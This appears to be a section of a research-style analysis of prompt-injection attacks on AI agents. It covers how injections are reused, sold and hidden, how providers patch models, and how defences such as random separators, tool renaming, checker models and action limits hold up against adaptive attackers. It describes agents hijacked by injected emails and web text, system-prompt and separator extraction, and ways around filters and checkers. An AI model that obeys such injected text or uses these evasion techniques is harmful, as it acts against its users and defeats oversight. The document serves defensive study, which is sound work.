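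Coruna needed five browser exploits to cover its range of iOS versions, because each worked on only some of them. Prompt injections have less definite limits. Some work on models from several developers, but the same text can fail completely when the scaffold changes.

An attacker could keep several injections and choose one for each visitor, as exploit kits do with exploits. Ayush Paul's site already did part of this by showing its instructions only to Claude.

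Attackers can make software exploits hard to see when they use them. Coruna's developers encrypted many of its components, and two of the spyware programs used with DarkSword deleted crash reports that might have revealed the attack. A prompt injection has to reach the model in a form it can interpret, and the text often stays in an email, web page or log afterwards. Attackers can hide it from people, for example with white text on a white page, but anyone who examines the source can still read it, though possibly no one will.

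Recovering a software exploit from an attack can take considerable skill. Google obtained the complete Coruna exploit kit only when criminals began using it widely, and partly because one of them accidentally deployed a version that left the exploits and their code names visible. By contrast, someone who sees a prompt injection can simply copy it, although the rest of the attack may be harder to copy. Reusing EchoLeak, for example, would also have required a way to get data out of the new product.

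**Rediscovery.** Two researchers who find the same software flaw can point to the same mistake in the code, but it is much less clear when two prompt injections are the same. Two people will almost never write identical text, though they may easily use the same template, and even more easily the same strategy. A rediscovery rate for injections would therefore depend heavily on whether researchers counted matching texts, templates, or strategies. The rate would probably be high for strategies, because automated tools tend to repeat a few tricks, but no study seems to have measured it.

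### Why an injection is hard to sell exclusively

In an exclusive sale, the seller of an exploit promises not to sell it to anyone else. The buyer can't fully check whether the seller keeps this promise, but can try to keep the exploit secret by using it on only a few targets. A buyer who puts an injection on a public web page gives up that secrecy immediately, because competitors, researchers and the model's developer can read the text and reuse or report it.

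Exclusive rights would also be hard to define. A seller who promises to sell a certain paragraph only once can still change a few sentences and sell the new version to someone else. The buyer would want exclusive use of the template or strategy, but other people may already know it or find it independently.

The seller also has a problem, because a buyer will want to see that the injection works before paying, but a buyer who reads it no longer needs to pay. The seller could demonstrate the attack without revealing the text, or rent out a service that plants the injection for the customer, much as Blackhole's author rented out servers. Renting out the service would hide the text from customers until the attack started, but not from people who later saw the page.

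Keeping an injection exclusive is more realistic when it is delivered through a private channel. An injection emailed to one company may be seen only by that company and its suppliers. Spies who want to attack a few valuable targets might therefore pay for an exclusive injection, while criminals who want to reach every agent that reads a popular website would have little reason to.

Buyers seem to pay more for exploits that work on widely used software. Bilge and Dumitras cite industry estimates that zero-days sold for between $5,000 and $250,000, and that exploits for popular systems such as Windows, iOS and the main web browsers could sell for more than $100,000. The price also depended on how complex the exploit was, so popularity may not be the only reason for the higher prices. A buyer might similarly pay more for a prompt injection that works on many products, but would need tests on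 several of them, because success on one product is weak evidence of success on another.

### Why a template can outlast its wording

A filter may start to detect a particular injection, or a new version of the model may stop following it. The attacker can then keep the injection's structure and reword it. Malware authors similarly repackage exploits so that antivirus software no longer detects them. Allodi and colleagues note that repackaging can take minutes with automated tools.

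Suppose a company blocks each wording after an average of 1,000 uses, and each time has a 10% chance of also finding a way to stop the whole template. If every new wording works as well as the last, the attacker can expect to use the template 10,000 times across ten wordings before it fails, which is ten times the average for a single wording.

New wordings won't always work as well. Most of the prompts that GPT-5.4 wrote from older techniques failed, but an attacker needs only a few that work.

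In ordinary software, too, a technique can remain useful after an individual flaw is fixed. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that several groups now have Coruna's advanced methods and can combine them with newly discovered flaws. Similarly, leaking data through images worked on earlier chatbots and then, in a new form, on Microsoft 365 Copilot.

### Is there a market for injections?

The most direct evidence comes from criminal forums. In July 2026, the security company Proofpoint reported in *Notes from Underground* that people on closed forums were developing tools and services for indirect prompt injection and advertising them for sale. Some of the advertisements and discussions described injections in calendar invitations and malicious online advertising. According to Tarre's *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (2026), sellers offered some of these products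 by monthly subscription.

A subscription suits a product that often stops working and is easy to copy. The customer pays for a supply of new injections and help delivering them, so the business can continue when a single injection stops working. Blackhole's author solved a similar problem by updating the exploits on rented servers.

But an advertisement doesn't show that anyone bought the product or that it worked. Sellers on criminal forums have reason to exaggerate, and Proofpoint sells protection against such attacks, so it has some reason to draw attention to them.

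Sophos' *AI in the underground* reports that criminals have made more offers to hire or work with AI specialists since January 2026, including advertisements for prompt engineers. This is only indirect evidence of a market in injections, because a prompt engineer might instead help write scam messages or get a chatbot to answer forbidden questions.

Most criminal interest in AI still seems to lie outside prompt injection. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) finds that criminals mainly use AI to speed up routine work, such as drafting fraudulent emails. People who pay for that kind of service want an AI that works for them, rather than an injection for taking over someone else's.

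There are also lawful buyers, such as the companies that paid bounties for Comment and Control. Bounties encourage people to look for injections, but the buyer wants to block the attack rather than use it.

Sellers compete with free copies of anything they offer. Free software can generate "Summarize with AI" buttons, and researchers regularly publish working techniques, so a seller has to offer something customers can't easily get for themselves, such as regular updates, access to victims or tests against a particular product.

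The evidence from 2025 and 2026 therefore suggests an early trade in tools, services and expertise. None of these reports documents an exclusive sale of a single injection, or an injection passing from its first owner to later buyers as Coruna apparently did. Such sales could easily stay secret, but there is also good reason to expect few of them, because injections are easy to copy.

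## Central fixes and differences between deployments as defences

Reusing an injection helps an attacker only while it works on many deployments. The model's provider can stop the injection on all of them by changing the model they share. Developers can also make their deployments different enough that the attacker has to repeat part of the work for each one.

### From a report to a fix

Google's process for products such as Gmail and Docs shows what a central fix involves. Gavish (2026) reports in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated attack programs, outside researchers and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it duplicates a known one, record its technique and impact, and assign someone to deal with it. Google then generates variants of the attack, uses some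 to retrain its defences, and keeps others for testing.

The fix itself can go in several places:

| Change | Speed | Products it protects |
|---|---|---|
| A rule in code, such as blocking a text pattern or removing certain links | Fastest, because it needs only a new setting | Those that apply the same rule |
| A retrained filter | Usually faster than retraining the main model | Those that use the same filter |
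| A retrained model | Slowest | Those that move to the new version |

Google uses rules for what Gavish calls "point fixes" while it works on the slower changes. A rule that blocks a text pattern won't stop versions of the attack that lack it, but retraining on many variants may stop the attack template itself.

Willison sees an advantage in centralised systems like OpenAI's, because a company that can monitor all its users should notice a new attack quickly and leave it little time to work. This applies best to a provider's own products, where the provider can also see what the tools did.

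### How quickly fixes arrive

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all described how they harden their models, but in these accounts they don't give the time between finding a new injection and having a model that resists it. The known times are for changes to scaffolds. Google fixed its Gemini CLI project in four days, Anthropic fixed Claude Code Action in six, and Mozilla confirmed its fix for Tabstack after 19. After 144 days, Microsoft had no fix that covered the whole class of self-copying injections in Copilot for Word.

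OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company finds and fixes prompt injections in Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent, letting it test each injection in a simulator and read the agent's private reasoning. In one attack, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a malicious email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. After the search uncovered a new class of attacks, OpenAI trained the agent's model against them and gave the new version to every Atlas user. OpenAI doesn't mention giving this version to developers who build their own browser agents on its models, so a central fix for one product may not reach the others.

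Later attack models had a wider effect. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that the company has used them in training every production model since GPT-5.3. One early version produced attacks that used fake reasoning steps, which worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 when an attacker sent them directly. They work less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that retraining can weaken a whole strategy and not just one wording, though the improvement took several versions of the model.

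Automated attackers have also improved. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) described people as consistently better than automated methods at breaking the leading models. In OpenAI's July 2026 test on a copy of the Arena, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human participants broke it in 13%. A provider that can find attacks this well may be able to block many of them before outsiders discover them.

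After training, the results are much better for direct injections than for indirect ones. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna, the three models in the GPT-5.6 family. The direct test used the attacker OpenAI had used in training, so it probably makes the model look safer than it would against a new attacker.

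Anthropic's figures show how much an attack success rate depends on when the attacks were collected. When Claude Opus 4.5 was new, Anthropic reported a success rate of about 1% for attacks on its browser agent with the latest safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* uses stronger attacks from professional testers and reports a rate of 16.7% for Opus 4.5 with the safeguards of that time. Anthropic also changed some test settings, so the attacks may not account for the whole difference.

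On the newer test, attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time against Claude Opus 5 alone. None succeeded once Anthropic added a scanner for web content and a classifier that compares each action with the user's request. A company that builds another browser agent on Opus 5 gets the resistance that comes from training, but it may have to supply its own scanner and classifier.

### Products that a fix doesn't reach

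Providers often let developers keep using a fixed version of a model so that their products don't change unexpectedly. A product pinned to an old version stays exposed to injections that a newer version fixes until its developer tests the new version and switches. When people have downloaded a model's weights, the provider can publish a better version but can't change or withdraw their copies.

A few unfixed deployments can be enough to keep an attack profitable. In the earlier example, each deployment brought in $74 on average and cost $4 to attack. Suppose a share *x* of deployments still run the vulnerable version and the attacker can't tell which. Each attempt then earns, on average,

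$74*x* − $4

An attacker who already has the injection can profit from it until *x* falls below 5.4%, so the fix has to reach almost 95% of deployments to stop them. An attacker who still has to pay the $50,000 discovery cost would need *x* to be at least 12.2% to break even across 10,000 deployments. An attacker who can tell which products run the old version is harder to stop. If 500 of the 10,000 remain vulnerable, attacking only those would bring in $35,000 after per-deployment costs, which is less than the discovery cost but still a profit for an attacker who already has the injection.

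### Blocking paraphrases

A blocklist is quicker to update than a model, but an attacker can get around a simple one by changing a few words. Abdelnabi and colleagues tried a more flexible blocklist in the second phase of their email competition, which ran from March 13 to April 17, 2025. They generated paraphrases of attacks from the main phase and used them to set, sentence by sentence, how similar a new text had to be for the list to block it.

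They also updated the text classifier, used newer models in the detector of internal activity, rewrote the judge model's prompt, added defensive instructions and separators to the system prompt, and removed special markers from incoming emails. Participants made 90,916 submissions in this phase, and none beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences combined.

This is encouraging for central fixes, but the competition can't show which change was responsible because the organisers made them all at once. The text classifier did worse against the new attacks. The table shows the share of attacks each detector caught, counting only those that made the model call the email tool.

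| Detector | Main-phase attacks | Second-phase attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Original text classifier | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Updated text classifier | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| Internal activity of Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Internal activity of Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Judge model | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The update raised the classifier's detection rate by 6 to 7 percentage points on each set of attacks, but both versions' rates were 18 to 19 points lower on the new attacks than on the old ones. The blocklist had forced participants to write different texts, which were harder for a text classifier to recognise. The activity detectors caught more of them, perhaps because a successful injection still has to change what the model is doing, whatever its wording.

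Some techniques also survived the blocklist. GPT-5.4 later wrote new injections using 12 groups of techniques taken from successful attacks in this second phase, and some of those injections worked on newer models. Blocking text may become less useful as attacks come to look more like ordinary messages. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, deceiving the agent as a fraudster would deceive a person.

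### Differences that already exist

Differences between scaffolds already stop many reused injections, even when developers don't try to create them. *INFUSE*, published in October 2026, replayed attacks that had worked in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple scaffold that gives the agent only a command line. With the same model, task and attack, 102 of 456 (22.4%) also worked in Claude Code or Codex CLI. The rate ranged from 9.3% for GPT-5-Nano in Codex CLI to 35.7% for Gemini 3 Flash in Claude Code.

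Part of this loss is probably unrelated to security. Some of the attacks would have failed if repeated in Mini-SWE-Agent. In addition, GPT-4o-mini, which accounted for more than half of the replays, completed the user's task in only 20.5% of its runs in Claude Code and 13.6% in Codex CLI. A model that has trouble using a scaffold will also have trouble carrying out an attacker's instructions in it.

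Reuse can still be profitable despite the loss. At a success rate of 22.4%, the attacker in the earlier example would break even after 1,226 deployments instead of 715.

An attacker can avoid some of the loss by practising on a copy of the target. OpenAI gave GPT-Red a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on it, GPT-Red attacked the real agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50 and cancelling another customer's order. Deliberate differences between deployments can make such a copy misleading if the attacker can't reproduce them.

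| Deliberate difference | What the attacker has to redo | If the attacker learns the details |
|---|---|---|
| Secret or random separators | Getting the model to obey | They can imitate a fixed separator, but not one that changes with every request |
| Renamed tools | Getting the model to call the right tool | They can use the new names until the developer changes them |
| Different protective instructions | Getting the model to obey | They can practise against the same instructions |
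| A separate checking model | Getting the action past the checker | They can practise against a copy of the checker |
| Limits on actions | Finding a permitted action that serves their goal | The limits still apply |

An attacker who has to repeat any of these steps for each deployment can't spread that work over many targets. Differences between deployments also make more work for the defender, and Schneier's objection that diversity takes money and expertise applies to a developer who must test every variation.

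### Random separators

Many scaffolds put separators around outside text and tell the model not to follow instructions between them. An attacker who knows the closing separator can include it in the injection, so that the text after it appears to come from the developer. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, choose a separator at random for each request to make this harder.

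If there are *n* separators, the attacker has a 1/*n* chance of guessing the right one. Let *p* be the chance that an injection works with a wrong guess. If a correct guess always works, the overall success rate is

1/*n* + *p*(*n* − 1)/*n*

Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues used 84 separators with an average *p* (the chance that an injection works without the right separator) of at most 5%, which gives an attack success rate of up to 6.1%. Using 1,000 separators would only reduce this to 5.1%, because nearly all the remaining successes come from injections that don't need the right separator. In tests with 1,200 attack texts, the measured success rates ranged from 1.83% on GPT-3.5 to 8.17% on Llama 3. Choosing a separator took only 0.06 milliseconds per request.

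If a product chooses its separators from a fixed list, an attacker who learns one can reuse it whenever the product chooses it again. In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) therefore generate a new separator for each request from the time, a session number and a random value. The table compares success rates for some of the attacks they tested.

| Attack and model | Fixed list | New separator each time |
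|---|---|---|
| Disguised spelling and urgency, Llama 3.3 | 88% | 38% |
| Same attack, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 38% |
| Instructions split into pieces, Llama 3.3 | 87% | 13% |

The difference on DeepSeek is small enough to be chance. The improvement on Llama is real, but unpredictability probably doesn't explain it. The disguised-spelling attack was a fixed text that didn't use the separators, so it didn't matter whether the attacker could predict them. The new separators may instead have helped by marking the text more clearly, since they were long and contained the words "BEGIN" and "END", features that Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues had already found effective.

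Neither study used an attacker who adapts to the defence. The closest evidence comes from the email competition, where one defence used separators with random endings and replaced the spaces in emails with a random string. In the profit-forecast scenario with GPT-4o-mini, 53% of the teams that faced this defence eventually beat it, so it held up slightly better than the text classifier but worse than the judge model.

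Marking text this heavily can also make a product less useful. Almost no attacks beat the same defence on Phi-3 when the input was long, but Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't properly process the complicated format. In *AgentVisor*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that this type of marking cut the success of their most effective indirect attack from 45% to 0.3%, while the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 85% to 62.5%.

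### Keeping a secret from people who can talk to the model

The model has to be given a separator to use it, so an attacker may be able to get the model to reveal it. Dorzhiev and Liu found that Llama revealed its separators every time an attack asked it to repeat them. Using a new separator for each request makes a revealed one useless in later requests, but doesn't keep the current one secret. Similarly, *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) argues that changing the structure of the whole system prompt doesn't help if the model treats a request to encode or reformat the prompt as a legitimate task.

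Persistent attackers are good at extracting such secrets. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker revised its approach over hundreds of rounds, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With only their default protections, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all their secrets within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer. The only defence that held was ordinary code that checked each answer before the user saw it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. The same kind of check could stop separators from leaking. Even a well-kept secret may offer little protection, since QueryIPI's attacks worked as well with a related public prompt as with the exact one.

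### Comparison with address-space randomisation

Operating systems use a similar idea called address-space randomisation, which puts a program's code and data in different memory locations each time it starts. An exploit that relies on a particular location usually crashes the program if the location is even slightly wrong, because the processor uses exactly the address it is given.

*StruQ* (2024) found that separators resembling the real ones worked nearly as well as exact copies in attacks on an undefended model, so keeping the separators secret is not enough. The researchers then trained the model to recognise only special reserved separators and used a filter to remove those from outside text. After that, none of the imitation separators they tried worked, though this solves the problem only for attacks that imitate separators.

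Both kinds of randomisation are weaker if the secret stays the same over many attempts. *Reasoning about Probabilistic Defense Mechanisms against Remote Attacks* (2017) describes a defence that scrambles a program's instructions with a 32-bit key. Guessing the whole key at once could take up to 4.3 billion attempts, but if the key never changes, an attacker can sometimes guess it eight bits at a time, in at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts. Changing the separator with every request prevents such gradual guessing, but an attacker can still learn from repeated attempts which wording the model tends to follow, because the weights stay the same.

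### Renamed tools and rewritten text

Changing the names of an agent's tools should stop an injection that calls a tool by name, but an attacker can instead describe what a tool does and let the model find the right one. The email competition's organisers kept the email tool's name secret and added a random ending to it, but attacks still made the assistant call it about 41,000 times. In one successful email, the attacker posed as a colleague and referred only to a useful tool that the user had recently shown them. The competition had no version with ordinary tool names, so the number of attacks the random ending stopped is unknown.

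*Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents* (2026) describes renaming tools as a defence against malicious tools that imitate legitimate ones. It also tests a stronger defence, in which a language model writes a new description of each tool based only on the tool's code. This removed the injected text from the descriptions and cut the attacks' success rate to zero, usually with little harm to the agent's accuracy. This method can't be used on an email or web page, because the user wants the agent to read the outside text itself.

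Paraphrasing outside text before the agent reads it is less reliable. In *INFUSE*, paraphrasing cut the average attack success rate by 16.3 percentage points across five models, but attacks became slightly more successful on two of them.

### Hardened instructions

A developer can also add explicit instructions to ignore injections. *INFUSE* tested this on 20 attacks and up to ten tasks where agents were especially vulnerable, and the attacks' average success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. Putting labelled separators around outside text reduced the rate by 32.5 percentage points. These reductions were measured on the hardest cases, so a developer shouldn't expect the same percentage-point drop in ordinary use.

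The hardened instructions raised the share of tasks completed by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but lowered it by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. *AgentVisor* found that similar instructions gave much less protection. The most effective indirect attack succeeded 47% of the time with them and 45% without them. The two studies used different wordings, models and tasks, so a developer can't assume that instructions that worked in one product will work in another.

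If many developers copy the same protective instructions, their deployments also become more alike. An attacker could then develop one injection that beats those instructions and use it against all of those deployments. The attack text in both studies stayed the same, so the results don't show how well protective instructions resist an attacker who revises the injection.

### A separate checker

A second model can check each action before the agent takes it. An injection that fools the agent might also fool the checker, since injections often work on several models. Ying and colleagues avoid this by hiding the outside text from the checker. The checker receives the system prompt, the user's request, a short record of earlier steps and the proposed tool call. It then checks whether the tool is appropriate, whether the action serves the user's goal, and whether details such as the recipient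 match the request.

If the checker objects, the agent gets one chance to propose something else. On average, attacks succeeded 0.65% of the time with this system, and the agent's usefulness fell by 1.45%. But the attacks were hand-written and didn't adapt to the checker. The agent also carries out its second proposal unchecked, so an attacker might try to influence that one instead.

A defence that does well against standard attacks can do much worse against adaptive ones. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that sees only whether each injection succeeded. A language model uses the earlier attempts to infer what kind of defence is in place and write a new version. On GPT-4o-mini, a filter called PIGuard stopped every attack in the standard test, but the adaptive attacker succeeded 28% of the time. The search scored each injection on several user requests, so the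 resulting injections were suited to reuse. An attacker may therefore need to run the search only once for all deployments that use the same filter.

### Limits on what the agent can do

Of the five defences that almost completely stopped the standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini, only Progent also held against the adaptive attacker. Progent restricts the agent's tool calls to those that fit the user's request. An email assistant summarising messages, for example, might not be allowed to send any. The model can still follow an injection, but any tool call outside those limits fails.

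This kind of limit doesn't need to be secret. An attacker who knows the rules still can't send an email if the rules forbid it, and has to find a harmful action that the rules allow. If each deployment has different rules, the attacker may have to repeat that search for each one.

The drawback is that someone has to know in advance what the agent should be able to do. That is easy when the user names an action and its details, but harder when the user asks the agent to do whatever an email says. Ma and colleagues found that attacks were much more successful on open-ended requests like this. Limits strict enough to stop these attacks would also block some of the work the user wants done.

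Such limits also may not hold against stronger attackers. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing Progent and a similar system, CaMeL, against attackers who know the rules and optimise their text, but leaves the outcome open. Ma and colleagues' attacker didn't know which defence it faced. Earlier attackers who fully knew the defence and had access to the model's weights brought the success rate against many published defences back above 90%.

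### Who should be told

A researcher who finds an injection in one product usually reports it to that product's developer. If the cause is in the model, its provider and the developers of other products built on it also need to know. The researcher can get some idea of the cause by trying the injection in a few scaffolds with the same model, though success in all of them wouldn't prove that every product is vulnerable.

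Existing systems for reporting flaws are poorly suited to weaknesses in a model that many products share. A CVE entry normally names a product and its affected versions, so one such weakness could lead to hundreds of separate entries or to none.

Rewards can also direct researchers' attention to products. OpenAI pays researchers who show a realistic way for an injection to expose user data. This is a sensible way to find urgent problems, but someone who discovers that a model follows a certain injection template may have to find a product where the template does damage before earning a reward.

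*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard forms for reporting flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and shared infrastructure for passing reports to everyone affected. The last proposal is the most relevant to reuse, because an outside researcher can't know which products run a model. The provider of a hosted model has a list of its customers, but nobody has a complete list of who runs downloaded weights.

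Telling everyone about an injection at once would be risky. If each of 1,000 developers has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the details, the chance that at least one does is 63%. It is probably safer to tell the provider first and give developers the details once there is a fix for them to install. Developers could still get an early warning about which abilities to restrict, without the injection itself.

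### Publishing attack data

The teams behind the two large competitions made opposite choices about releasing their data. Abdelnabi and colleagues released all 208,095 distinct prompts, the competition software and most of the defences. The main exception was Microsoft's text classifier, for which they released only the results. They had told participants in advance that they would publish the submissions.

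Dziemian and colleagues published the Arena's test environment but only 95 of its attacks, all of which worked on Qwen but failed on every closed model. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on models with published weights. The British and American government AI institutes received everything, and other researchers can ask the team to run the full test for them.

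Publishing a full dataset lets small companies and independent researchers train filters, test products and check the results. The full email data also showed that models could do well on older tests and still be vulnerable to attacks written by people. Only 95 of the Arena's attacks are public, so a company that builds a product on someone else's model can't train its own filter on most of them. Those 95 are also a weak test for a product that runs a more resistant model.

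The case against publishing is that it gives attackers working text. Many of the email prompts still worked unchanged on newer models, so old attacks can remain useful to criminals as well as researchers. Developers can also train models on published attacks until the models pass the test but are not much better at resisting new attacks.

The different choices make some sense given what each team had collected. Most of the email attacks targeted two small models in a simulated product, while the Arena's attacks worked on leading models that companies were using at the time. The Arena's team could also give its data directly to the developers best placed to retrain those models. Even the Arena's limited release carries some risk for companies that run Qwen on their own machines, since the public attacks may keep working until each company changes its model or adds another defence.
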